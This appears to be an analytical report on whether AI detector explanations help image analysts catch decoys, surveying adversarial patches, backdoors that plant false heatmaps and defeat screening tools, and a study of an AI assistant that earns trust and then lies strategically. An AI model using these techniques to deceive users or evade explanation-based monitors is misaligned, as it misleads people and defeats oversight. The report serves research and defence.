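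Any cover on the roof would probably cause much of the fading. Across the whole test set, the decal made the model lose 11.1 percent of the visible vehicle pixels beneath it and only 1.9 percent elsewhere. But a pattern made for one known image can hide parts of a vehicle that it does not touch. When the researchers computed a separate patch for each of 24 images, with no limits on color, the model lost 47 percent of the vehicle pixels outside the patch.

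These experiments tested patterns rather than decoys, but the formula implies how a good decoy would affect the heatmap. The heatmap depends only on the last feature maps and the network's calculations after them. If a plywood launcher produces the same feature maps as a steel one, its heatmap will be identical, with the heat on the tube and wheels, where a trained interpreter would also look. The heatmap would correctly show why the network reported a launcher, and it could make the analyst more confident that the decoy was real.

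A poor decoy might produce an odd heat map, perhaps with little heat on wheels of the wrong size, but a real launcher with its wheels in shadow might also produce an odd map.

The map can still help indirectly, by showing whether the detection depends on the launch pad, which would be there even without a launcher, or on the tube, which a decoy maker would have had to copy accurately.

When a launcher is hidden in a shed, there is no detection to explain. The analyst could still ask for a "launcher" heatmap of the area, but the shed hides the features that the heatmap would highlight. Rescaling the heatmap could also mislead him, because it would brighten even a log or a stretch of road that faintly resembles a launcher. This too is reasoning from the formula, not an experimental result.

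### Fooling the model and the explanation together

An attacker can adapt to a heatmap as he would to any other warning test, by looking for changes that produce both a wrong answer and an innocent-looking map. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, did this systematically. (Their lead author is a different Zhang from RAND's.) Their program searched for a change to the image that minimized

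error in reaching the chosen answer + λ × difference from the chosen heatmap,

while keeping the change too small for people to see. The number λ sets how much the heatmap matters.

Researchers attacked two image classifiers using 1,000 photographs and four kinds of explanation map. The first kind shows how sensitive the classifier's score is to each pixel. The second uses the network's last feature maps, much as Grad-CAM does. The third replaces parts of the image with noise to see which parts the answer depends on, and the fourth trains a separate network to draw the map. The attacks succeeded 96 to 100 percent of the time, and the explanation maps stayed close to those of the unaltered photographs. On average, the area that was bright on both maps was more than half of the area that was bright on either.

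In a further test, the researchers picked the wrong answer and the target heatmap at random. The target might be a bright circle anywhere in the picture. The attacks still succeeded at least 99 percent of the time, with heatmaps close to the targets. If an attacker can choose the answer and the explanation separately, the explanation cannot fully account for the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each explanation method describes only one aspect of the network's behavior, so the attacker only has to make that aspect look normal.

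They also proved that a method called integrated gradients ties the answer and the map together to some extent. It changes a baseline image gradually into the final one and adds up how much each pixel contributed to the change in the score. If the baseline is the unaltered image and *c*ᵢ is the contribution of pixel *i*, then

change in score = Σ *c*ᵢ ≤ Σ |*c*ᵢ|.

A large change in the score therefore requires large contributions in total, but the inequality does not determine where they appear. The test images had 50,176 pixels, so a change of 0.9 in the score could average about 0.00002 per pixel. An analyst would also have no unaltered image to use as the baseline.

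Zhang and colleagues changed every pixel and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the classifier and the explanation. Subramanya and colleagues used patches, which are closer to what someone can put into a scene, though they too altered image files, by pasting the patches in. They computed a second set of patches with an added penalty for any heat the explanation placed on the patch.

| Network | Patch | Gave the attacker's chosen answer | Heat on the patch |
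|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Ordinary | 99.98% | 76% |
| VGG19 | Disguised | 78% | 7% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 100% | 62% |
| ResNet-34 | Disguised | 90% | 8% |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 71% |
| DenseNet-121 | Disguised | 94% | 5% |
| GAIN | Ordinary | 94% | 38% |
| GAIN | Disguised | 95% | 3% |

An evenly spread heatmap would put about 8 percent of its heat on the patch, so the disguised patches received no more heat than expected for their size. The disguise made the attack less reliable on three of the networks, but not on GAIN, which its developers had trained specifically to produce better heatmaps.

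The patch must have caused the wrong answers, since nothing else in the image had changed. Grad-CAM probably failed to highlight it because each position in the last feature maps depends on a wide area of the image. A patch can therefore raise the values at neighboring positions, which the heatmap then highlights.

### Patches that people also miss

A person would have noticed most of these patches without a heatmap. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, made patches that are also hard for people to see. Their program finds a place where the network is sensitive and the picture is busy enough to hide changes, then alters the brightness of the pixels there while keeping their basic color. Each patch covered 14 percent of the image, and more than 99 percent of them made the network classify the image as a toaster.

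Dutta and Zhang showed 20 pairs of images, one altered and one clean in each pair, to 28 people with a background in machine learning. The participants picked out the altered image in 4.2 percent of pairs with near-invisible patches and 94.5 percent of pairs with cruder patches. They had the advantage of a clean image for comparison, and most already knew about adversarial examples.

The heatmap did not help much either. Its hottest point lay outside the patch in about 70 percent of the altered images. In the rest, it fell on the patch, but the program had deliberately put the patch in areas important to the network's output, so heat there might not look suspicious.

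Some automatic defenses use saliency maps to find patches. Against two of these, an older, more conspicuous type of patch succeeded 0 and 1.4 percent of the time, while the near-invisible patches succeeded 99.8 and 89.8 percent of the time. The near-invisible patches also always got past SAC, the patch finder that had trouble with natural-looking patches.

These patches stayed effective as they became harder to notice, whereas patches in earlier tests often weakened. But the attacker had a large advantage, because he knew the network completely and computed each patch for one particular image file. A missile brigade could not tailor a patch to a satellite image in this way. Printed versions worked 70 percent of the time in a smaller test, but Dutta and Zhang say reliable use in the physical world would need further work.

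### A trigger planted during training

An attacker who controls a model's training can train it to give a false explanation. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) trained a network on tiny photographs to answer "automobile" whenever a picture contained a small white square. They also trained it to produce the same heatmap it would have produced without the square. The square changed the answer at least 99.8 percent of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within about one percentage point of the original, so a normal test would not have revealed the trigger.

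The false heatmaps also defeated SentiNet, a screening program that relies on heatmaps. SentiNet cuts out the part of an image that the heatmap highlights and pastes it into other images. If the model's answers for those images change too, the part is probably a trigger. Noppel and colleagues could use SentiNet's measurements to separate images with an ordinary trigger from clean ones with at least 97 percent accuracy. Accuracy was at most 66 percent when the trigger was disguised, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

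This attack requires changing what the training program optimizes. Slipping corrupted images into an opponent's data, as Chinese writers have proposed, is not enough. A brigade could not carry out the attack by itself, but a dishonest supplier could, and so could an intruder who replaced the finished model. A heatmap is therefore a poor check on a detector from a source the service does not trust.

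### Whether several explanations are safer than one

An attack on one kind of explanation often fails to fool another. Zhang and colleagues measured how far an attack moved an image's heatmap from the normal one, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they aimed the attack at the network that draws heatmaps, that network's maps moved by only 0.01. Maps from the feature-map method moved by 0.17, compared with 0.22 under an ordinary attack that ignored heatmaps. Maps from the method that replaces parts of the image moved by 0.20, compared with 0.28. A second explanation would therefore have shown most of the disturbance that an undisguised attack causes.

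The protection is incomplete. Subramanya and colleagues tried their disguised patches on a method that slides a small black square over the image and records how far the score falls. The share of the method's heat map that fell on the patch dropped from 80 to 32 percent, although they had computed the patches only for Grad-CAM. An analyst might still notice 32 percent, which is about four times the patch's share of the image. Noppel and colleagues found that their planted triggers generally did not fool other methods, apart from a mild tendency to carry over between two similar ones.

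In their survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) describe a defense that averages the maps from several explanation methods. The average stayed close to the original when the attacker had targeted one of the methods. They also found that existing defenses did not clearly address planted triggers.

An enemy's obvious response is to attack all the explanation methods at once. Zhang's team and Noppel's both raise this possibility, but neither tested it. A fixed, publicly known set of methods would probably fail as earlier published tests for manipulated images did, so a service should keep its choice of methods secret.

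Explanation methods also disagree about untouched images, because they measure different things. A service would have to find out how often they disagree about known launchers before treating disagreement as a warning.

Several explanation methods are therefore worth trying on images from outside suppliers, which someone could have altered. They should help little against a good decoy, because every method would highlight the same plywood tube.

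### Explanations as a test before use

Explanations are more useful to the people who test a detector than to an analyst with a single report. Testers know which launchers are real, can look at hundreds of images, and usually work without an opponent interfering.

Cannaday and colleagues had only indirect evidence that their launcher detector relied on the background. A tester could compute heatmaps for several hundred known launchers and measure what share of the heat falls on the concrete pad. If the share is high, the tester can run the detector on images of empty pads and of launchers parked on grass. If it reports launchers on the empty pads and misses the ones on grass, it depends on the pad.

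He should run that second test even if the heatmaps look good, because the disguised patches show that Grad-CAM can miss the cause of an answer. Other methods can be worse. Subramanya and colleagues cite earlier checks in which Grad-CAM did well but some methods produced maps that did not depend on the network or its training data.

Changing the scene can reveal things nobody would think to look for in a heatmap. Shrestha and colleagues put a plain grey square on the roofs of simulated vehicles as a comparison for their decals. With the square on a box truck, the model outlined the truck more accurately in 96 percent of the images. The model had been missing much of the large, featureless box, and any object on the roof gave it more evidence of a vehicle. Trying to hide that truck with a simple panel might have made it easier to find.

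Analysts can receive findings like these as a standing warning. An analyst who knows that a detector responds strongly to launch pads can distrust any report from a site where the pad looks empty, without interpreting a heatmap in the few seconds he may have for each report.

### Camouflage designers can use the same tools

The brigade can also use heatmaps to decide what to hide. Schwegmann (2022), in *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition*, proposed using Grad-CAM and a similar tool, LIME, to learn what an AI system's decisions depend on, then designing camouflage to lower the system's performance. The same tools would help measure whether the camouflage worked. He also proposed testing the camouflage on human observers and finding the best compromise between deceiving them and deceiving the AI system, because the features people notice are not necessarily the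 ones a network uses. Schwegmann and Hübner (2024), in *Counter AI methods against visual reconnaissance*, returned to the idea of hiding the key features that explanations identify.

If the heatmap highlights the tube, a designer can cover only that part of the vehicle, and a decoy maker can spend his money on a convincing tube and build the rest cheaply. Dutta and Zhang's program already uses Grad-CAM heatmaps in this way to decide where to put a patch.

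Unlike the analyst, the designer owns the launcher, so he can photograph it with and without a cover and see how the score changes, and he knows that nobody has tampered with the photographs. But he does not have the foreign detector and must use a substitute. Schwegmann notes that the features a network relies on depend mostly on its training data. An explanation of a substitute trained on parade photographs might highlight the tube when the real detector relies on the launch pad. Covering the tube would then leave the launcher as easy to detect as before.

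### Written reasons

A written rationale is easier to check than a heatmap because it makes statements about the object, but an attack on the classifier can also change those statements. In an early experiment, described in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) trained a program to describe animals by attributes such as the color of a bird's belly. The program gave an ordinary photograph of a painted bunting the attributes "red belly" and "blue head". After a small computed change to the photograph, the classifier labeled the bird a herring gull, and the attributes became "white belly" and "white head". The attack had targeted only the classifier, but the attribute program used the same network's internal features, so its description changed to match the wrong label.

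Anyone looking at the photograph could see at once that "white belly" was wrong. In another example, the heatmaps of a blackbird looked much alike before and after the attack, but the attributes clearly differed. Reasons given in words may therefore expose some adversarial patterns that a heatmap would not.

The attributes were also harder to disturb. On the bird photographs, the weakest attack cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 81 to 31 percent. The accuracy of a second classifier, which chose the species from the attributes, fell from 77 to about 57 percent. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least a quarter of the attacked images, and each disagreement could have been used to flag the image for a person to check.

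With a decoy, the software's explanation does not contradict the image. If the software explains its report of a missile launcher with "long tube, eight wheels, launch pad", the analyst can check each item and find that it is true of the plywood copy too.

An attacker who controls a detector's training can also choose which readable features appear in its explanation. Noppel and colleagues tested this on a classifier that detects malicious Android apps and lists the ten features that mattered most. Their trigger, a set of web addresses inside the app, made the classifier label every malicious app that contained them harmless and replaced almost the entire list with features typical of harmless apps.

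Current vision-language models take in images and write whole sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list of attributes, so the 2019 experiment does not show how often their reasons are wrong. Gulshad and colleagues distinguish explanations that justify an answer in terms people understand from explanations that trace what caused it. If one program detects the launcher and a separate language model receives only the image and the label, the language model can describe what launchers usually look like, but its text cannot show whether the detector relied on the concrete. If a single model does both jobs, its text might reflect the calculation behind the detection, but someone has to test whether it does.

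A tester can check a rationale by changing the feature it names. If the rationale cites the missile tube, the tester can blank out the tube in the image and run the detector again. If the score stays at 0.97, either the tube did not matter or the other features were enough without it. If the score drops sharply, the tube was a real cause of the score. A decoy would pass this test too, because blanking out its plywood tube would lower the score in the same way.

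## Whether people notice deception when shown explanations

An explanation helps against decoys if it makes an analyst doubt dummies more often without making him doubt real launchers just as much. If it only makes him more suspicious in general, he will catch more dummies but also reject good detections. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on people who use explanations, mostly with everyday photographs. Many asked participants to predict the software's label for a picture whose contents they could recognize. An analyst looking at a possible decoy already knows the label and must instead work out what is in the picture.

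### Predicting the software's mistakes

The most encouraging result comes from *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021), in which 160 people predicted how a network had labeled a series of photographs. Each question offered two labels. If the network had mislabeled the photograph, the choices were its wrong label and the correct one. Some of the photographs were natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that people recognize easily but networks mislabel with high confidence. For example, the network labeled an accordion as a breastplate.

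Forty people saw no explanation, forty saw heatmaps, forty saw example pictures for both labels, and forty saw both heatmaps and examples. The paper reports results as regression coefficients, and the formula that turns a detector's margin into a score also converts them to percentages for a typical participant. For example, the coefficient for confidently misread images without an explanation is −1.06, which converts to 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.06), or 26 percent.

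| Explanation | Correct predictions, confidently misread images | Correct predictions, correctly read images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 97% |
| Heatmaps | 49% | 95% |
| Example pictures | 35% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 88% |

Without an explanation, people usually assumed that the network would choose the same label they would, so they predicted only about a quarter of its confident mistakes. Heatmaps almost doubled that share, apparently by weakening this false assumption. But people still did no better than chance, since random guessing between the two labels would be right half the time.

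Heatmaps raised people's accuracy by 23 percentage points on the images the network misread but lowered it by just under 3 points on the others. They would therefore increase the total number of correct predictions only if the network misread more than about one image in ten. Example pictures would do so only if it misread almost half. By that measure, either would have suited the first stage of the Chinese missile search, in which more than 95 percent of the reports were wrong, but neither would suit a detector whose reports are right 95 percent of the time. This comparison treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but an intelligence service might accept several needless checks to catch one decoy.

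The task is more like spotting a computed pattern than spotting a decoy. If a pattern makes a detector report a launcher in an empty field, the analyst can see that the field is empty, but a good decoy fools the analyst too.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could learn how a network behaves from past cases. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognize the cat or horse in each of 14 new photographs. For each one, participants studied 12 similar photographs with the network's results: six hits, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of those 12 examples, but nobody saw a heatmap of the new photograph.

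Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7 percent of the results correctly, compared with 55.1 percent for those without. That is less than one extra correct answer for every 14 predictions, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. Seeing the network's scores made no significant difference.

Even with heatmaps, participants correctly predicted only 49 percent of the false alarms and 44 percent of the misses. Participants in general overestimated the network, expecting it to succeed 67 percent of the time when it succeeded on 43 percent of the photographs. The researchers had chosen photographs of middling difficulty, so people might do better on a more ordinary mix.

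The heatmaps of misses were nearly useless because they highlighted very little, as one would also expect for a hidden launcher.

Heatmaps also drew people's attention to specific parts, such as legs and ears, and away from general properties, such as color and background. Features that a heatmap can point to made up 84 percent of the answers from participants who saw heatmaps, compared with 55 percent for the other participants. An analyst might likewise study the highlighted tube and pay less attention to the missing tracks around the vehicle.

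### Searching for an unknown flaw

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations reveal that a model has learned a false cue (*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*). They added a cue, such as a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background, to training pictures of one class so that the model learned to rely on the cue instead of the object.

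In the study's human experiment, 200 participants judged models that identified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some knew that the model might rely on a false cue. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The comparison group saw only the model's answers. The table gives the median ratings.

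| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people without a warning, and that only named concepts worked for people with one, when the cue was visible. The median ratings suggest that explanations helped slightly more than that. Without a warning, heatmaps and named concepts each lowered the rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3 and left the sound model at 4. But a rating of 3 indicates hesitation and might not keep a bad model out of use. The training pictures lowered both ratings equally, so they seem only to have made people more suspicious. A warning alone did not help either, since people who had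 one but saw no explanation still gave the flawed model a 4.

Each method works best for someone who already suspects the right cue. A heatmap can highlight a tag only if the picture contains one, and a method that uses named concepts can expose the tag only if it is on the list of concepts. A tester has to start from a picture that contains the tag to find the influential training pictures that also contain it. In computed tests on X-rays and dog pictures, the methods also struggled to reveal reliance on a blurred background even when the testers knew about it. Some heatmaps highlighted the tag even for models that did not rely on it, which could make a tester reject a sound model.

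An inventive deceiver puts the analyst in the position of the participants who had no warning. The brigade chooses the trick, has good reason to choose one that is not on the analyst's list, and does not tell him which images contain it. Once someone exposes the trick, the analyst is more like the participants who had a warning. If he knows that the enemy paints stripes on trucks, he can ask how much the detector's score depends on stripes, but he can also simply look for stripes himself.

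The comparison is limited because the participants judged whole models, and the flaw lay in what the model had learned. A decoy can fool a model that has learned exactly what it should, such as the shape of a missile tube. The experiment is therefore more relevant to testing a detector before use than to checking a single report.

### Deciding what is in the picture

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, came closer to the analyst's problem by asking people whether the software was right. They made small computed changes to photographs from 20 categories, which cut a network's accuracy from 77 to 8 percent. They showed paid online workers the photographs with the network's labels and asked whether each label was relevant to the picture. Five workers judged each picture, and a label counted as accepted if at least four agreed with it.

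Workers accepted 22 percent of the wrong labels when they saw the whole picture, and 31 percent when they saw an explanation that showed only the eight regions that mattered most to the network. Stock and Cisse describe this as mitigating the attack, because the mistakes seemed more reasonable to the user, but it would make the attack more harmful for an analyst who needs to catch mistakes.

Some of the accepted labels had a basis in the picture. For instance, the network labeled one jeep an ambulance, and the explanation showed a red cross on it. In other pictures, the explanation cut away the surroundings that would have shown the label to be wrong. People also saw the explanation instead of the picture, whereas an analyst would normally see both. The result therefore supports keeping the whole image in view more than it supports avoiding heatmaps altogether.

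Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of people using heatmaps and similar maps. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55 percent found some benefit, 30 percent found some harm and 70 percent found no effect on at least one measure. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a study could report several results. They don't measure the size of the effects.

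The task people were given explains much of the disagreement. The maps often helped people who had to judge the software, for example by predicting its answers or finding a bias, mainly when the software was wrong. They rarely helped people who had to judge the picture, and then mainly when the software was right. This makes them poorly suited to checking a decoy, where a person has to judge the picture when the software is wrong.

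Some studies in the review suggest how the harm occurs. According to Müller, Maehigashi and colleagues found that heatmaps highlighting sensible places could make people agree with the software whether it was right or wrong. A heatmap of a good decoy would also highlight a sensible place. Sayres and colleagues found that maps helped physicians recognize a disease that was present but led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients. Nguyen and colleagues found that maps lowered people's accuracy on very difficult, deliberately altered pictures.

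Most participants in these studies were laypeople, and only about 9 percent of the studies used experts on the kind of image shown. Müller also had to exclude experiments on finding targets, because they compared people who had both the software and its maps with people who had neither. Older research on highlighting in visual inspection suggests that correct highlights help people find targets, while wrong ones lead them to miss real targets and report false ones.

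The closest military experiment concerns naval mines. In *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024), sonar operators classified images of the seabed with different levels of assistance, from none to a classifier with heatmaps. The heatmaps slowed the operators down and did not improve their classifications. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, a related paper, measured correct classifications, false alarms and time, and reached the same conclusion.

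These operators resembled image analysts much more than online workers do, and the images came from their own field. But the published findings cover classification in general, not whether heatmaps helped operators recognize a fake or disguised mine. No published experiment appears to have given image analysts real and decoy targets and compared their judgments with and without explanations. Military services may have run such tests and kept the results secret.

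### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

A written rationale could mislead people more than a heatmap because it makes an argument. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested this on 205 people recruited from an American university and an online work platform. Each participant saw 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, each with an AI system's answer and reasons. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model had written the reasons for both kinds of answer, and the researchers had removed the least convincing ones. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based that rating on.

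Participants said they had relied on the explanation in about 65 percent of cases. In those cases, they trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones. Their average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both averages are only a little above the middle of the scale.

Participants who relied on their own knowledge did better, with average trust of 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Some of that gap may exist because people tend to cite their own knowledge when they know the answer, and they cited it for only 20 percent of the wrong answers. The most persuasive explanations generally sounded like an expert's, with a neutral tone and citations, statistics or equations.

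The experiment had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it cannot show how much trust the explanations added. It also measured how people rated their trust, not how they would act. The attacker in the experiment controlled the text, which a missile brigade normally would not. But the brigade may not need to, since even an accurate description of a good dummy supports a false conclusion. The analyst's best protection would probably be knowledge from elsewhere, such as a report that the brigade has ordered inflatable launchers.

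In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI assistant first earns trust and then abuses it. They had 25 teams of three university students play 25 rounds of a trivia game. In each round, the players could see an AI assistant's answer while they discussed their own, then divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right.

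For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75 percent of the time. After that, it chose when to lie by predicting how the team's trust would change. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer of the player who had been most accurate so far. Thirteen teams faced an assistant that had learned to predict trust from data on earlier players, and their scores fell significantly. The other twelve faced one that used a simpler psychological model, and the drop in their scores could have been chance. Each team's scores were compared with its own earlier rounds, so fatigue might also explain part of the decline.

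The teams learned to distrust the assistant only after it had lost them points, even though the game revealed the right answer after every round. Analysts seldom find out the right answer that quickly, so they would probably learn much more slowly. The game did not test explanations. A brigade cannot choose a detector's answers as freely as the researchers chose the assistant's, but it can save its dummies until analysts have come to rely on the detector.

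### Ratings of trust and satisfaction

Researchers often ask people whether they like or trust an explanation, which is easier than testing whether it helps them catch errors. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, showed heatmaps from three kinds of model to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated each heatmap from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification.

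The students' average trust was 2.02 for heatmaps from ordinary models, 3.08 for those from models trained to resist small computed changes, and 3.14 for those from resistant models that also smoothed their internal feature maps. They found the ordinary heatmaps noisy and the smoothed ones clear. But on unaltered images from the two collections that supplied the pictures, the ordinary models were wrong 9 and 10 percent of the time, and the smoothed models 19 and 20 percent. The smoothed models were far more accurate on images with small computed changes, so they may deserve more trust where an attacker can alter images. The students could not have known either difference in accuracy from the heatmaps, and the study did not test whether they would notice a wrong classification.

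The mine-hunting study shows the same gap between opinion and performance in professionals. About half of the operators saw some use in the heatmaps, although the heatmaps had slowed them down without improving their classifications. Other studies did not test users. *Can we trust this prediction?* assessed explanations of sonar classifications on 20 images, using visual inspection and computed measures such as how concentrated a heatmap is. Such measures can help developers choose an explanation method, but they cannot show whether an operator would doubt a decoy.

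### An experiment that would settle the matter

The missing experiment would give trained image analysts a detector's reports on real launchers and dummies, with and without explanations, and measure how well the analysts tell the two apart. The researchers would need to know which targets were real, so the images would have to come from an exercise in which one team parks both launchers and dummies at the same sites. If the sites were different, analysts might recognize the dummies by their surroundings. The team should also be able to see how well its dummies worked and improve them between rounds.

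One group of analysts would see the image with the location and score reported by the detector. A second would also see a heatmap, and a third would see written reasons. A fourth should see a sham heatmap that highlights the whole vehicle regardless of what the detector used. Müller mentions studies in which deliberately uninformative heatmaps improved performance as much as real ones, perhaps because they made people look again. All four groups should have the same amount of time, since an explanation is of little use if analysts would do as well by spending that time on the image.

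Dummies should be rare, perhaps one report in ten, because analysts who expect half the launchers to be fake will be unusually suspicious. Half of each group would get a briefing on one type of dummy, and the test would include that type and a new one. This would allow a comparison of known and unknown tricks, as Adebayo and colleagues did with false cues. Analysts should not learn the answers until the end.

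The researchers would count two kinds of error: dummies that an analyst accepts and real launchers that he doubts. A standard way to combine them is the sensitivity index,

*d*′ = *z*(share of dummies doubted) − *z*(share of real launchers doubted),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A higher *d*′ means that the analyst is better at telling the two apart. These invented results show why both counts matter.

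| | Dummies doubted | Real launchers doubted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 10% | 1.03 |
| Explanation that only adds suspicion | 60% | 22% | 1.03 |
| Explanation that helps | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |

The two explanations would look equally good in a study that measured only how many dummies analysts caught. Suppose an analyst reviews 400 reported launchers, 40 of them dummies. With the explanation that only adds suspicion, he catches 24 dummies instead of 16 but doubts 79 real launchers instead of 36. A service might accept the extra false alarms if checking a launcher with a second sensor takes few resources, but it could get the same result without any explanation by telling its analysts to be more suspicious.

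The experiment would also need images in which the detector reported nothing. Some would contain launchers under nets or partly behind trees, and others would contain none. Analysts given explanations could ask for a "launcher" heatmap of any area, including faint traces. The researchers would compare how many hidden launchers each group found and how much empty ground it marked for another look.

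The study would need more analysts than most such studies, but still a feasible number. The researchers would need about 385 judgments of dummies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 percent in the share of dummies doubted, if every judgment were independent. But judgments by the same person tend to be similar. With a modest correlation of 0.05 and 40 dummies per analyst, the number of judgments needed roughly triples, which means about 29 analysts in each group. At a minute per report, each analyst would need a little under seven hours for the 400 reports. Recruiting about 115 trained analysts for a day would probably be harder than building the dummies.

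## What past deception of sensors and analysts suggests

The four historical cases below partly substitute for the missing experiment with image analysts. In each, a target hid from American sensors or fooled them, and outsiders later learned at least some of the truth. Photo interpreters, sensor operators and pilots judged the data without neural networks, and their superiors could ask them why they believed it, so the cases give some idea of how much asking helps.

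### Trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of jungle roads and paths through southern Laos. From late 1967 the United States listened for trucks there with a sensor network called Igloo White. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the network had about 20,000 sensors, mostly microphones and seismic sensors, which pick up ground vibrations. Aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a computer center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand.

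A signal from one sensor meant little, because wind, thunder and animals, especially frogs, also set sensors off. Crews dropped sensors in strings of five or six. Analysts at the center did not see what passed, but worked out its direction and speed from the order and timing of the signals. If two sensors 200 meters apart responded 36 seconds apart, for example, whatever had passed was moving at 20 kilometers an hour, a reasonable speed for a truck on a bad road.

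Later sensors let analysts check a signal. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, describes a device that combined a seismic sensor with a microphone. When the ground shook, someone monitoring the device from Thailand could turn on the microphone and listen for engines, although *Air & Space Forces Magazine* says that only the crews of the relay aircraft could listen directly. One microphone picked up a North Vietnamese sergeant ordering a soldier up a tree to fetch a sensor's parachute, because he wanted the cloth for his girlfriend's dress. An enemy would find it hard to fake many details like that.

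The North Vietnamese found many of the sensors. Guides pointed them out to passing troops, who hurried by in silence. The magazine reports that the North Vietnamese also drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees, presumably to fool chemical sensors that reacted to sweat and urine. Nalty suggests that they may have played recordings of truck noise. Neither account says how often any of this worked. An analyst listening to the sensors would have recognized the animals but could not have told a good recording from real trucks.

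Nalty is more definite about tricks aimed at aircrews. The North Vietnamese built dummy truck parks with wooden or canvas vehicles, visible from the air but not so obvious that they looked suspicious. They also put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks. When gunfire lit the fuel, the flames blinded the aircraft's infrared sensors and made it look as if the crew had just destroyed a truck.

The crews could explain their claimed kills. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, vouched for his unit's claims because "if the thing didn't blow or burn, . . . it wasn't a kill". That rule is clear, but a can of fuel in an old wreck satisfies it, just as a plywood tube could satisfy a written rule for recognizing launchers.

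The Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign, reported about 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. At the end of that third season, analysts at Nakhon Phanom estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time, about a sixth of the number reported hit that season. Imports could explain part of the difference, as could damaged trucks that were repaired and hit again.

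During the 1969–70 season, the Air Force tried to check the claims by flying reconnaissance jets over stretches of road at dawn to photograph the night's wrecks. In the first six weeks, the flights confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills, but the Air Force left its totals unchanged. There were reasonable explanations for the missing wrecks. Crews may have reported the wrong coordinates, bad weather sometimes delayed the flights by a day or more, and the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks into the jungle.

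Most of the disputed claims probably did not come from Igloo White. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the published totals do not separate out trucks found by the sensors, and that the most successful gunships mostly found their own targets. A wartime study by CHECO, an Air Force history program, gives figures for Commando Bolt, the strikes that the sensor center directed. From October 1970 through April 1971, crews reported 338 trucks destroyed in 2,586 strikes on moving vehicles, along with 1,460 secondary explosions and fires. Those 338 trucks are less than 2 percent of the 20,000 in the season's overall claim. The count is uncertain, because weather completely hid the results of nearly 40 percent of Commando Bolt truck strikes over a slightly different period.

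Other agencies did not believe the totals. Senate staff wrote in 1971 that most American officials, including Air Force officers, discounted them by about 30 percent, and that the latest year's total greatly exceeded the number of trucks the embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. The CIA, citing its agents on the enemy side, and the Defense Intelligence Agency adopted a formula that removed 75 percent. The 20,000 trucks became 14,000 under the first discount and 5,000 under the second. The magazine calls the 75 percent discount arbitrary, and neither discount measured the error.

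The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later partly defended the claims. He found that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported roughly matched the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. According to Nalty, North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 through 1970. That figure could fit the claims for the first two seasons, but it is harder to reconcile with the 20,000 claimed in the third, unless most of those trucks were only damaged. North Vietnam ordered many more trucks in 1971, though Nalty thinks it was more likely preparing for its 1972 invasion than replacing losses.

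Air Force analysts at first subtracted claimed truck kills from estimated truck imports. They stopped when they realized that communist countries could easily replace the losses, and in 1969 they tended to compare kills with sightings instead. That comparison could not expose decoys, because a wooden truck could count as both a sighting and a kill.

The network's misses became apparent only when North Vietnam invaded the South in March 1972 with tanks, trucks and artillery that American estimates had not accounted for. An intelligence officer told Congress that the sensors had detected unusual traffic. But C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst who reviewed the failure, concluded that much of the equipment had probably traveled part of the way on roads unknown to the Americans. Crews could plant sensors only along roads they had already found, so a well-hidden road produced no signals that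 would prompt a search, and listening to the microphones could not reveal it.

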